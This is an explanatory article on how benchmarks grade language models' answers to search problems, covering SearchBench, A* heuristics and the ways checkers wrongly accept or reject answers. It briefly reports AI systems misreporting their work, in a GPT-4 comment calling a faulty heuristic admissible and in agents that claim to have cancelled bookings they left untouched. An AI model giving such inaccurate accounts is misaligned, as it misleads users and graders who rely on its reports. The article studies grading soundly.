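# Grading language models' answers to search problems: feasibility, optimality and relative runtime

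## Search problems and how an answer is checked

A search problem is the task of finding a combination or sequence of actions that satisfies given conditions, from a very large number of possibilities, often while minimizing a quantity such as distance or number of moves. Sliding-tile puzzles, delivery routes and staff rosters are all search problems. Researchers use them to test language models, the AI systems that produce text and computer code, partly because a program can mark the answers without a human judge. The program can test whether an answer breaks a rule, whether it reaches the goal, whether a better answer exists and, if the answer is itself code, how long that code runs. *Navigating the Labyrinth* (Borazjanizadeh, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) introduced SearchBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a marking procedure) that uses all four tests.

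### The parts of a search problem

An instance is one concrete case of a problem type, such as a particular scrambled board of the sliding-tile puzzle. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as the position of every tile. An action turns one state into another, and the rules determine which actions are allowed in each state. The search starts from an initial state and must reach a goal state. Each action has a cost, and the cost of an answer is usually the sum of the costs of its actions. If every slide costs 1, the lowest-cost answer is the one with the fewest slides.

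Search problems are difficult because there are so many possible sequences of actions. If each state allows up to $b$ actions and reaching the goal takes $d$ actions, there are up to $b^d$ sequences to consider. In SearchBench, the median $b$ is 12 and the median $d$ is 14, which gives about 1.3 quadrillion sequences.

The rest of the discussion uses a much smaller example, cut down from a SearchBench problem about taxed coins. The coins are 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, with taxes of 1, 2, 1, 3 and 5 in that order. The task is to pick coins one at a time, using each at most once, so that they add up to 12 and the total tax is as low as possible. Each coin after the first must be even if it is smaller than the one before it, and odd otherwise. The first coin can be any of the five and is taxed like the others. The state is the list of coins picked so far, an action is picking another coin, the goal is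 a total of 12 and the cost is the tax.

| Answer | Obeys the order rule? | Total | Tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [7, 5] | No: 5 is smaller than 7 and odd | 12 | 4 | Infeasible |
| [3, 5] | Yes | 8 | 2 | Feasible, misses the target |
| [8, 4] | Yes | 12 | 7 | Correct, not optimal |
| [5, 7] | Yes | 12 | 4 | Optimal |
| [3, 5, 4] | Yes | 12 | 4 | Optimal |

An answer is feasible if it obeys all the rules, correct if it is feasible and also reaches the goal, and optimal if it is correct and no other correct answer costs less. Only the sets {4, 8}, {5, 7} and {3, 4, 5} of these coins add up to 12. Each set has exactly one order that obeys the rule, so the instance has three correct answers, and the lowest tax is 4.

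### Three forms of answer

A language model can write the solution directly, as a list of coins or moves. It then has to do the whole search in its own text, including any backtracking (abandoning a line of choices and returning to an earlier state). *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks in which such answers became much worse as the instances grew.

A language model can also write a program that does the searching. The grader runs the program and treats its output as the answer. One program can handle every instance of a problem type, and the grader can measure its running time. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had language models write only the code for the components of a search, such as the function that lists the states reachable from a given one. With a few calls to the model, they solved every instance in their datasets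 for four search problems. The earlier methods in their comparison needed hundreds of thousands of calls and solved fewer instances.

The language model can instead hand the whole search to a solver, which is general-purpose search software. To do this, it writes a formal model of the problem, with variables, constraints and a quantity to minimise. For the coins, the formal model might have a variable for each position in the list, constraints for the order rule and the total, and an instruction to minimise the tax.

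The form in which a language model must answer affects its score, even when nothing else changes. Wang and colleagues gave three language models the same 100 problem types, with 4,577 instances in all. They asked for plain Python, Python that calls the OR-Tools solver, and a formal model in the MiniZinc language, which OR-Tools then solved. With a prompt that asked only for a correct solver, GPT-5.3-Codex got 63.4% of instances right in plain Python, 70.2% in Python with OR-Tools, and 52.2% in MiniZinc. The last two used the same solver, so the 18-point gap between them has more to do with how well the language model writes each notation than with how hard the problems are.

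### What the grader does

The grader is the whole automatic procedure that turns a model's output into a mark. The part of it that tests an answer against the rules and the goal is the checker. Suppose the output contains the answer [8, 4]. A full grader then goes through these steps:

1. It extracts the answer, by finding the list in the output and converting it to data. If the output is a program or a formal model, the grader has to run it first.
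2. It tests the rules. Both coins are in the instance, neither appears twice, and 4, which is smaller than 8, is even.
3. It tests the goal: 8 + 4 = 12.
4. It recomputes the cost from the instance's own tax table, 5 + 2 = 7, and ignores any total that the language model stated.
5. It compares that cost with a reference, the best cost that the benchmark's authors obtained with their own solver. Here the reference is 4, so the answer is not optimal.
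6. If a program produced the answer, the grader records how long it ran and compares this with the time of the authors' solver on the same instance.

The order of the steps matters because [3, 5] has a tax of only 2, so a grader that compared costs first would rank it above every correct answer. Step 5 has to compare costs because [5, 7] and [3, 5, 4] are equally good, and a grader that looked for one stored list would fail one of them.

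Some benchmarks don't record these steps separately. Wang and colleagues record only whether a program returned an answer in the required format within 256 seconds, and whether that answer passed. GPT-5.3-Codex's plain Python programs returned a well-formed answer on 78.1% of instances, including nearly 15% of instances where the answer was well-formed but wrong. Their definition of "correct" is also stricter than the one above, because for the 42 problem types with something to minimise or maximise, an answer has to be optimal to count. Under that definition, [8, 4] would fail.

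Wang and colleagues imposed the time limit externally and told the language models not to write their own limits, because the models had often added ones that cut the search short.

### Finding, checking and proving

Steps 2 to 5 take little computation. For step 5, this is only because somebody has already found the number to compare with, which may have taken a lot of computation.

Computer scientists call an algorithm quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has evidence that a program can check quickly in this sense. An example is "Can some of these coins, in a permitted order, add up to 12?", where the evidence is the chosen coins, listed in order.

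Evidence that is easy to check may be hard to find. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can check a list of 300 names by looking up all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group. A quick algorithm for any one of tens of thousands of such problems, including route planning, would give a quick algorithm for all of them. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

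In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable to make a logical formula of a certain shape true, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The proof changes little for graders. As Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem (the shortest round trip through a list of places) or Subset Sum, which is the coin problem without the taxes and the order rule. The best algorithms for these still take roughly $2^n$ and $2^{n/2}$ steps respectively on $n$ places or numbers. Even for 3-SAT, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search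 on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

Optimality is even harder to establish. The list [5, 7] proves that an answer with a tax of 4 exists. For it to be optimal, there must also be no answer with a tax of 3 or less, and the list is no evidence of that. This claim, like the claim that an instance has no solution, is about every possible answer. For the hard problems, nobody knows a general way to give short proofs of such claims, and most complexity theorists doubt that there is one. With five coins, a program can check all 325 ordered selections. One published SearchBench instance has 36 coins, which gives about 69 billion subsets, even before counting the different orders.

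Finding an optimal answer can take far less time than proving it optimal. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents a tour that takes 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days. Anyone with the table of walking times can confirm that figure with some 82,000 additions. According to the university's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun, a specialist in finding good tours, received the data on 10 December 2024 and found this tour the next day. Proving that no tour is shorter took about two more months, and the whole project used roughly 44 years of processor time. A grader in December could have confirmed the tour's length but not that it was optimal.

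The proof uses lower bounds on the length of a tour. The team loosened the rules so that a tour could use a fraction of a link between two bars, which makes the problem far easier to solve. Every real tour still satisfies the loosened rules, so the best loosened answer can't be longer than the best real tour, and its length is a lower bound. The team then raised the bound by adding rules that all real tours satisfy. They also split the tours into cases, such as those that use a certain link and those that don't, until the bound in every case ruled out a shorter tour.

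Such a proof can be written down as a certificate, extra evidence that lets a program check the claim without repeating the search. Checking a certificate can still take a long time. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents one for a problem that had taken over 136 years of processor time to solve. Verifying the tour's length was "a simple computation", but verifying that no tour is shorter took 568.9 hours, or about 24 days.

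Benchmarks mostly avoid this by including only instances that their own solver can finish. The longest reference run in SearchBench took 599 seconds. This limits the test regardless of how capable the language models are, because an answer's optimality can be graded only if the reference solver or a proof has already established the optimum.

### A* search

SearchBench's reference costs come from A*, an algorithm that finds a least-cost answer without trying every possibility. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues also ran breadth-first search, which explores all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on. It was too slow to use, and had not finished some of the easiest instances after 12 hours.

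A* keeps a list of partial answers and scores each one by $f = g + h$, where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ is an estimate of the cost still to come. It repeatedly takes the partial answer with the lowest $f$ off the list and replaces it with every permitted one-step extension. It stops when the answer it takes is complete.

The function that supplies $h$ is called the heuristic. It is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost, which makes it a lower bound like the floor in the bar tour. For the coins, one admissible heuristic uses the lowest tax per unit of value, which is the 5 coin's rate of 1/5. The tax on whatever value is still missing from 12 must be at least a fifth of that value. At the start this gives 12/5 = 2.4, and since taxes are whole numbers, no answer can cost less than 3. The bound doesn't rule out a total of exactly 3, so proving that 4 is the minimum still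 takes some search.

After one step the list holds [5] with a total of 2.4 (tax 1, plus 7/5 for the missing 7), [3] with 2.8, [4] with 3.6, [7] with 4.0 and [8] with 5.8. A* takes [5] and adds [5, 4] at 3.6 and [5, 7] at 4.0. The second is a complete answer, but A* does not stop yet, because candidates with lower totals remain. It takes [3] and adds [3, 5] at 2.8 and [3, 7] at 4.4, then takes [3, 5] and adds [3, 5, 4] at 4.0. Next it extends the partial answers [4], [5, 4] and [4, 5], at 3.6 each, but none leads to a complete answer below 4.0. Now nothing on the list has a total under 4.0, so A* can return [5, 7] or [3, 5, 4], depending on how it breaks ties, without ever extending [8].

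To see why the guarantee holds, let $C$ be the cost of an optimal answer. Until A* stops, the list contains some beginning of an optimal answer. The heuristic does not overestimate the remaining cost, so the total for that beginning is at most $C$. A complete answer that costs more than $C$ has a total above $C$, so A* takes the beginning of the optimal answer first.

Different sequences of actions can lead to the same state. Many versions of A* process each state only once, and the first sequence to reach it might not have the lowest cost. A stronger condition, consistency, prevents this problem. It requires that the estimate at a state never exceed the cost of one action plus the estimate at the state it leads to. The coin heuristic is consistent because picking a coin lowers the estimate by a fifth of the coin's value, and every coin's tax is at least that much. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues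 used heuristics that are provably admissible and consistent.

If the heuristic is not admissible, A* may return an answer that is not optimal. Suppose the heuristic estimated the remaining tax at 3 for every unit of value still missing, far above the true rate for any coin. Then [8] would have the lowest total after the first step, 5 + 12 = 17, against 18 for [7] and 22 for [5]. A* would extend it to [8, 4], whose total is 7, select that next and stop. It would return a correct answer with a tax of 7, and the output would not show that a tax of 4 was possible.

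## Feasible, correct and optimal as nested tests

SearchBench tests whether a language model can do searches like these, or write a program that does them, when the rules are unfamiliar. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues designed 11 problem types in five categories and wrote a generator for each type that produces instances of varying difficulty. The 1,107 instances, about 100 per type, all have solutions and require no more than basic algebra. They published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but the results below come from their earlier preprint and concern models from 2024 or before.

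Each problem type is a well-known puzzle with some rules changed. The sliding-tile puzzle has arbitrary numbers on its tiles, such as 97 and 12, and the player must put them in descending order. In the "traffic" problem, a driver must find the quickest route across a city, stopping at least once in each of three districts. In "city directed graph", a traveller on one-way roads must visit two named cities exactly twice and can visit any other city only once. The rules were changed because code for the classic versions is easy to find online, and a language model might reproduce it from its training data.

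### The three criteria

SearchBench uses "feasible", "correct" and "optimal" as already defined. Its feasibility test checks only whether any step breaks a rule, such as passing through a wall. A correct answer must also lead from the given start to the goal. Most reasoning benchmarks at the time recorded only correctness, and Borazjanizadeh and colleagues added the other two tests to assess models' abilities more fully.

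Each test includes the one before it, so the three rates always satisfy $F \ge C \ge O$. $F - C$ is the share of answers that obey the rules but don't get from the start to the goal, and $C - O$ is the share that solve the puzzle at more than the lowest cost.

In one of the published city instances, which has ten cities, the traveller starts in U and must visit A and X twice each. When GPT-4 answered in text, it gave the route U, L, O, A, X, A, X, which is infeasible because no road leads from X to A. A program that GPT-4 wrote for the same instance returned U, L, O, A, X, Y, A, X, which is optimal.

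The gaps between the rates can show what kind of method a model used. When GPT-4 wrote plain Python for the three route-finding types, it mostly chose depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes before backing up, and so may return a long route before it finds a shorter one. On the traffic problem, 50% of the answers were correct but only 13% were optimal, and on the city problem 28% were correct and 1% optimal. Recording only correctness would have made these programs look much better than they were. The third type, which involves jumping across a park of trampolines, doesn't fit the pattern, since 27% of the answers were correct and 22% were optimal.

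The infeasible answers include those that broke a rule, as well as programs that crashed, ran out of time, returned nothing or returned the wrong type of data. A low feasible rate can therefore mean that a model got the rules wrong, or only that its code didn't run.

### Two meanings of "feasible"

In operations research, the mathematical study of problems such as routing and scheduling, a "feasible" answer satisfies every constraint, including the target, which is what SearchBench calls "correct". For the five coins from earlier, the list [3, 5] obeys the order rule but adds up to 8 instead of 12, so it is feasible in SearchBench's sense but not in the operations research sense.

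This can mislead someone who knows only the other meaning. On one SearchBench problem type, "restricted sorting", GPT-4's best set of answers was 66% feasible and 0% correct. An operations researcher who saw only the first figure would wrongly think GPT-4 had solved about two thirds of the instances.

SearchBench's definition of feasible is so weak that an empty list meets it, since a list with no steps breaks no rule. An empty list is never correct, because even the shortest optimal solution in SearchBench has four actions. A program that always printed an empty list could therefore score 100% for feasibility without reading the problem, unless the checker treats that case specially. The published definition doesn't mention empty lists.

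By contrast, when GPT-4 wrote plain Python for the ten-city instance, its program considered only routes that never return to a city. No such route can visit A and X twice, so the list of valid routes was empty. The program crashed when it tried to pick the shortest one, and the grader recorded the answer as infeasible. If the program had printed the empty list instead, its answer would have met the definition of feasible, though it would have been no closer to a solution.

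The line between rules and goal is also not always obvious. The dataset's page, Hugging Face's *SearchBench*, lists the inputs for separate feasibility and correctness functions, and describes the first as checking the problem's "rules and constraints". In the coin problem, the total is naturally the goal. In the "magic square" problem, the player fills a grid with numbers so that certain rows, columns and a diagonal have given sums. A row with the wrong sum could count as a broken rule or as a goal not yet reached, and the feasible rate depends on how the benchmark classifies it. Because a correct answer has to meet both kinds of condition, this choice doesn't affect the correct rate. Correct rates are therefore easier to compare between benchmarks, provided that "correct" doesn't also require optimality, as it does for Wang and colleagues.

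### Results by method

Borazjanizadeh and colleagues tried five ways of prompting GPT-4. When it answered in text without examples, fewer than 9% of its answers were feasible and fewer than 1% were correct. Adding four worked examples raised the share of correct answers to 1.4%. When GPT-4 wrote a plain Python program for each instance, 11.7% of the answers were correct.

The authors then showed GPT-4 four A* programs for problems from other categories and asked it to write one for the instance at hand. This raised the correct rate by about five percentage points. The largest gain came from a method that they call Multi-Stage-Multi-Try, which splits the work in two:

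1. GPT-4 writes a general A* program for the problem type, with the numbers of one instance in a separate function called "initialize". An automatic test runs the program and checks that it returns a list whose elements have the right data type. If it doesn't, GPT-4 tries again. One problem type needed 13 attempts.
2. For each instance, GPT-4 rewrites only the "initialize" function. The A* program stays the same.

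With this staged method, 57.1% of GPT-4's answers were correct and 28.6% were optimal. The automatic test doesn't check the puzzle's rules or the answer's cost, so it can reject a program that doesn't run but not one that solves the wrong problem.

OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that reasoned at length before answering, got 18.6% correct in text and 38.2% with code. The text prompts had no examples, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4's result of under 1%. The 18.6% is also higher than GPT-4's score with plain Python. The staged method's 57.1% is hard to compare with any of the other figures because the method added worked examples, repeated attempts and a shared program all at once.

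### The missing start square

Borazjanizadeh and colleagues read through 50 of GPT-4's A* programs that had returned non-optimal answers, and checked seven parts of each. For the route-finding problems, the heuristic was sound in 93% of the programs, but only 13% recorded the route properly. Most often, the program left the starting point out of the list. (These percentages describe programs that had already failed, on five problem types that the authors picked because A* prompting had helped least or most there. They are not error rates for GPT-4's programs in general.)

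The easiest traffic instance shows how this affects the grade. The driver starts at row 5, column 7 and has to reach row 2, column 1. One legal route goes north to row 3, west to column 1 and north again. Rows 5 to 8 make up the third district, so the start is the route's only stop there. GPT-4's published program for this problem marks the third district as visited from the outset but leaves the start out of its list of stops. Every move in such a list is legal, but read literally, the list has the driver starting in the wrong place and includes no stop in the third district.

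The grader marks this answer feasible but incorrect. That is fair, because the instructions require the list to include the start. But a reader who sees "incorrect" will probably assume that the program failed to find a route, when it found one and left the start out of the list.

The effect on the scores may have been large. On the trampoline problem, the share of GPT-4's answers that were correct fell from 27% with plain Python to 4% with A* examples, while the feasible rate rose from 27% to 51%. The missing starting point probably explains much of the gap between 51% and 4%. It can't explain why the feasible rate fell on the other two route-finding problems, from 65% to 24% on the traffic problem and from 29% to 7% on the city problem. A* programs are longer than depth-first ones, and more of them failed to run.

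The staged method largely fixed the problem, and the published code shows how. The first-stage programs for the trampoline and city problems begin the route as an empty list, but the "initialize" functions that GPT-4 later wrote for harder instances already include the start. On the trampoline problem, the correct rate rose to 53%, and the feasible rate was 57%.

For the sliding-tile puzzles, the most common mistake was in the goal, which only 20% of the sampled programs encoded correctly. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues suspect this is because the puzzles' goals differ from the conventional ones. If so, the altered rules worked as intended, and the resulting errors show up as a gap between feasible and correct answers, because a program can make only legal moves and still reach the wrong arrangement.

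### One program for a hundred instances

The averages for the staged method combine very different results. These are GPT-4's rates for each problem type, in per cent:

| Problem type | Task | Feasible | Correct | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 puzzle | Slide tiles into descending order | 76 | 68 | 68 |
| 8 puzzle words | Slide letters to spell given words | 66 | 65 | 65 |
| Coin exchange | Reach a total at the lowest tax | 95 | 95 | 0 |
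| Water jug | Fill buckets to set levels in the fewest steps | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Colour sorting | Sort balls into tubes in the fewest moves | 91 | 91 | 0 |
| Restricted sorting | Sort blocks into stacks at the lowest cost | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic | Cross a city through three districts | 65 | 60 | 60 |
| Trampoline matrix | Cross a park with some diagonal jumps | 57 | 53 | 46 |
| City directed graph | Visit two cities twice each | 55 | 51 | 45 |
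| Magic square | Fill a grid to match given sums | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Consecutive grid | Fill a grid with rising or falling lines | 27 | 27 | 27 |

On coin exchange, GPT-4's program solved 95% of the instances but did not find the lowest tax in any of them. A weak program would have found it occasionally by luck, so a score of zero suggests one fault that affects every instance, and the published code contains such a fault.

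The coin program estimates the tax still to pay as the value still missing from the total. In the easiest instance the total is 208, so the first estimate is also 208. But the list [65, 64, 16, 19, 16, 2, 5, 5, 5, 9, 2] obeys the order rule, adds up to 208 and has a tax of only 48. The estimate is more than four times that tax, so the heuristic is not admissible and A* no longer guarantees an optimal answer, although a comment in GPT-4's code describes the heuristic as "admissible and consistent". The program also discards all other coins of the same value whenever it picks a coin, so it could never have produced this list, which has three 5s. Both faults can raise the tax, but neither makes the program break the order rule or return a wrong total.

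The water-jug program measures cost in steps but estimates the remaining cost in litres. Each step adds or removes one jug of water, while the estimate is the number of litres still missing. In one published instance, four buckets need a total of 1,182 litres, so the program's first estimate is 1,182 steps, although no optimal solution in SearchBench has more than 46.

In colour sorting, the program counts each misplaced ball once for every ball in its tube. Its first estimate for the easiest instance is 28 moves, though one of the paper's worked examples solves the same instance in 19. The program also fixes in advance which colour belongs in which tube, a choice the puzzle leaves to the player.

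GPT-4's program for restricted sorting has a different fault, in its goal test. The puzzle requires all blocks of the same color to be on the same stack. The program stops as soon as no stack contains two colors, so it accepts a position where two red blocks are on one stack and the third is on another. Because it looks for an optimal path to any position that passes this test, it is likely to omit the final moves that would bring the red blocks together. GPT-4's answers were 66% feasible and 0% correct.

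All four faults are in the code that every instance of the type shares. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues explain that GPT-4 scored similarly on easy and hard instances because the A* programs for the two differ only in their initial and goal states.

A few lines of code can therefore move the headline figure a long way. The unweighted average of the optimal rates in the table is

$$\frac{68+65+60+46+45+27}{11} = \frac{311}{11} \approx 28\%.$$

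Suppose that the coin, water-jug and colour-sorting programs had been optimal whenever they were correct. The average would then be

$$\frac{311+95+95+91}{11} = \frac{592}{11} \approx 54\%.$$

Repairing the programs might not achieve all of this. When its estimates are too high, A* tends to return the first complete answer it reaches, which is often faster than finding the best one. With admissible heuristics, some of the runs that now return a correct answer might have hit the time limit instead. The water-jug results may reflect this trade-off. GPT-4's plain Python programs solved only 7% of those instances, but 6% of the answers were optimal. The staged program solved 95%, and none of its answers was optimal.

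Zeros also appeared in the earlier experiment with A* examples, where GPT-4 wrote a new program for every instance, so bad luck with a single program doesn't explain them. On coin exchange, 31% of those answers were correct, and again none was optimal. On restricted sorting, 43% were feasible and none was correct. GPT-4 evidently tended to make the same mistakes each time. Still, these programs weren't independent either, because the same model generated each one from almost the same prompt, always using the most likely next word.

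The averages are less precise than they would be if the 1,107 results were independent, because about 11 programs decided most of the outcomes. With independent results, the 95% margin of error on an optimal rate of 28% would be a little under 3 percentage points. If the 11 problem types are the sample, their optimal rates have a standard deviation of about 29 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{11}$ gives a standard error of 8.8 points, and the 95% margin is about 20 points. This figure is rough, since five of the 11 rates are zero. It also answers a broader question, how GPT-4 would do on new problem types of the same sort, but that is usually what people want to know from a benchmark. Generating more instances of the same 11 types would hardly narrow the margin.

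The true number of independent trials is somewhat more than 11. GPT-4 rewrote the "initialize" function for each instance and could make a new mistake each time, which may partly explain why the rate for the sliding-tile puzzle is 68% rather than close to 0% or 100%. The 11 types also seem to differ, even within a category. GPT-4 solved at most 15 more instances of a type when one of the four examples was replaced with a solved problem from the same category.

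## Feasibility: what a checker accepts and rejects

SearchBench's scores depend on its checkers as well as on the language models. A checker can pass a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or fail a right one (a false rejection). The likely mistakes depend partly on how the checker works.

### Replaying the moves

When the answer is a sequence of moves, the checker can be a simulator. It starts from the initial state and applies the moves in order, rejecting the answer if the rules don't allow a move in the current state. After the last move, it compares the state with the goal.

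Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, used one such program, VAL, to check plans for a robot arm that stacks blocks. The arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and the block is on the table with nothing on top of it. In one test, GPT-4o described the actions and the problem in a formal language, and a planning program then searched for a plan. It found one for 64 of 100 problems, but only 60 of the plans were correct under the benchmark's own rules. The other four were valid only under GPT-4o's description, so a checker that used that description would have accepted them.

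A simulator can enforce a rule only if its state holds the information needed to test it. In SearchBench's city problem, the traveller must visit two cities exactly twice. If the state holds only the current city, the simulator can confirm that every road exists but can't count the visits.

A simulator can also accept a wrong answer if it skips illegal moves and carries on. Suppose a model answers the earlier coin problem (coins 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, with a target of 12) with [5, 8, 7]. The 8 is illegal because it is even and larger than 5. A simulator that skips it would pick only 5 and 7, reach 12 and accept the answer, even though the listed coins add up to 20.

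### Testing each rule on the finished answer

For answers with no moves to replay, such as a timetable or a filled-in grid, the checker can test the whole answer against each rule separately and pass it only if every test succeeds. This makes it easy to report which rules an answer broke. The main weakness is that if the programmer forgets a rule, no error appears and the checker can pass answers that break it.

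*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a checker for ZebraLogic puzzles, in which a list of clues determines which features belong to which house. By design, it tests only the answer's layout and whether its values are permitted, not whether the answer fits the clues. Any answer it rejects is wrong, but acceptance is very weak evidence that an answer is right. With five houses and five features, there are $(5!)^5$, or about 25 billion, ways to fill the grid using every value once, and only one fits the clues.

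### Translating the answer into a reference model

Some benchmarks already have a formal model of each problem, which their authors wrote to find the solution, and they can reuse it as the checker. Song and Cohen (2026), in *CP-SynC*, did this for 100 problems. Their procedure has three steps:

1. A short program $T$, specific to the problem, converts the answer $S$ into values for the reference model's variables.
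2. The grader adds constraints that fix those variables at those values.
3. A solver tests whether the enlarged model has a solution.

If $C$ is the set of constraints in the reference model and $X$ is the set of variables that $T$ fills in, the test is

$$S \text{ is feasible} \iff C \cup \{x = T(S)_x : x \in X\} \text{ has a solution.}$$

Here "feasible" has its operations research meaning, so a feasible answer must also reach any target the problem sets. Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2025), in *DCP-Bench-Open*, also test answers against a reference model. They judge the final solution rather than the model that the language model wrote, because two good models of the same problem may have entirely different variables.

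The conversion can hide mistakes. Song and Cohen illustrate theirs with the queens puzzle, which asks for $n$ queens on an $n \times n$ chessboard with no two in the same row, column or diagonal. The answer is a grid $B$ of zeros and ones, where $B_{i,j} = 1$ means a queen is in row $i$, column $j$. The reference model instead has one number per row, $q_i$, for the column of that row's queen, so the conversion is $q_i = \sum_j j \cdot B_{i,j}$.

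On a 4 × 4 board, the columns 2, 4, 1 and 3 are a valid solution. Now suppose an answer has two queens in the second row, in columns 1 and 3. The formula adds these up and gives $q_2 = 4$, so a board with five queens turns into the valid solution. The reference model can't catch the error, because its variables have no way to represent two queens in one row. The conversion program has to check separately that each row has exactly one queen. (Song and Cohen checked their conversion programs by hand, and the program for this puzzle may include such a test.)

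A similar problem can arise when the conversion fills in only some of the reference variables, because the solver then chooses the rest. This is harmless for variables that only help with the calculation. But if the conversion omits something that the answer got wrong, the solver may supply a correct value in its place.

### Why right answers fail

Many false rejections are unrelated to the problem being solved. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) audited 30 checkers for constraints such as avoiding a certain letter, and found that 5,733 of 55,962 reported failures, about 10%, were questionable. Nearly two thirds of these came from comments the model had added to its answer. For example, a text without a "j" failed because it ended with a note saying that it avoided the letter "j". Other checkers mistook the full stop in a list number, such as "1.",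 for the end of a sentence. Some of the failures are arguably fair, since a note is part of what the model wrote. Specifying in the prompt exactly where the answer begins and ends would remove this ambiguity.

Numbering is another common cause. One of Song and Cohen's example prompts asks for the row of the queen in each column but doesn't say whether the rows start at 0 or 1. The lists [2, 4, 1, 3] and [1, 3, 0, 2] therefore describe the same board, but a checker that requires numbers from 1 to 4 rejects the second. A checker that only compares the queens with one another accepts both, but unless it separately checks the range, it also accepts [10, 20, 30, 40], which puts every queen off the board.

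A checker that compares the answer with one stored solution rejects every other valid solution. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having a solver list all the solutions of each instance and accepting any of them. According to its survey, none of nine earlier reasoning benchmarks did so. The method suits small instances, such as its queens puzzles with at most 12 queens. The 12-queen puzzle already has 14,200 solutions, and for larger problems, checking the answer against the puzzle's rules is much easier.

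SearchBench's coin problem can have more than one optimal solution, because the same coins can often go in different permitted orders at the same tax. Matching answers against a single stored solution could therefore reject correct ones. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues describe the benchmark's cost functions as ensuring a single optimal solution, but their grader compares costs, so it doesn't depend on this being true.

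Reference models can also cause false rejections. Reflecting a solution of the queens puzzle left to right gives another solution, so a modeller may require the first row's queen to be in the left half of the board. This rule, called a symmetry-breaking constraint, saves the solver from searching both halves. In a checker, it would reject one of the 4 × 4 puzzle's two solutions, accepting [2, 4, 1, 3] but not [3, 1, 4, 2]. Michailidis and colleagues found such constraints in the first version of their benchmark, along with problem descriptions that left out necessary details, and corrected both by hand. Song and Cohen also removed symmetry-breaking constraints from their reference models.

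### "Unique" coins

Sometimes the prompt is ambiguous, and the right verdict depends on what its author meant. According to SearchBench's coin prompt, each coin in the list "is unique and can only be used once". But the easiest instance has 25 coins with only 15 different values, including five 2s. "Unique" could mean that each 2 is a separate coin, so an answer may include all five, or that an answer may include each value only once.

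The two readings give different grades, and even different optimal costs. Both of these lists add up to the target of 208 and obey the order rule:

| Answer | Tax | If each coin can be used once | If each value can be used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| [65, 64, 16, 19, 16, 12, 4, 5, 5, 2] | 44 | Optimal | Infeasible |
| [65, 64, 20, 16, 12, 8, 4, 19] | 52 | Correct, not optimal | Optimal |

These are the lowest possible taxes. If we ignore the order rule, we can find a lower bound by taking the coins with the lowest tax per unit of value first and using a fraction of the last one to reach exactly 208. The bound is 43.2 if values can repeat and 51.75 if they can't. Taxes are whole numbers, so the minimum is at least 44 in the first case and 52 in the second.

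The rest of the prompt supports the looser reading, because it includes a rule for when a coin is equal to the previous one, which could never happen if values couldn't repeat. GPT-4's program was wrong on this reading to discard the other coins of a value it had picked, though this was right on the stricter one.

The program's scores don't show which rule SearchBench's checker applies. A list without repeated values is feasible under either rule, so 95% of the answers could be correct under both. The optimal rate is more sensitive to the rule, because if the benchmark's solver allows repeats, GPT-4's program could not have found the lowest tax on this instance even with a perfect heuristic.

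The prompt also doesn't specify a rule for the first coin, which has no previous coin to compare with. GPT-4's program sets the previous value to 0 at the start. If a checker did the same and made no exception for the first coin, that coin would always count as larger than the previous one and would have to be odd. In the five-coin example, [8, 4] would then be infeasible instead of correct.

### Why wrong answers pass

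Besides missing rules, numerical tolerance is a common cause of false acceptance. Computers store most decimals only approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal exactly 0.3. Checkers therefore often accept a small deviation, either a fixed amount or a percentage. Whole-number problems don't need this tolerance. In the coin instance above, a checker with a 1% tolerance would accept any total from 206 to 210.

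A tiny tolerance can matter when a rule multiplies it by a large number. Suppose a delivery plan has a variable $y$ that is 1 if a depot is open and 0 if closed, and a variable $x$ for the number of parcels the depot sends. The rule $x \le 1{,}000{,}000\,y$ is meant to stop a closed depot from sending anything. If the checker accepts $y = 0.00001$ as close enough to 0 but tests the rule with the unrounded value, it allows up to ten parcels to leave a closed depot. Rounding $y$ to 0 before testing the rule prevents this.

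A checker may also rely on the language model's description of its answer. A grader that doesn't recompute the cost will mark [8, 4] optimal if the model's output gives its tax as 4. Song and Cohen's grader requires the stated cost to match the one that the reference model computes. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that carry out tasks such as cancelling a booking. Because an agent can write that it has cancelled the booking when it hasn't, the paper's instructions for writing checkers give the database priority over the agent's messages.

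When the answer is a program or a formal model, a correct result on one instance doesn't show that it works on others. Michailidis and colleagues tested this on 23 problems that each had several sets of data. The prompt gave GPT-5.1 one set, and the formal models it wrote solved that set correctly for 18 problems. Only 14 of those models also gave correct solutions for all the hidden sets. A common cause of such failures was hard-coding details of the visible data, such as the size of a list.

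### Partial credit

Song and Cohen fail any answer that breaks even one constraint, as do Michailidis and colleagues. A grader could instead score an answer by the share of constraints it satisfies. This gives more information about weak models, but the score can be hard to interpret.

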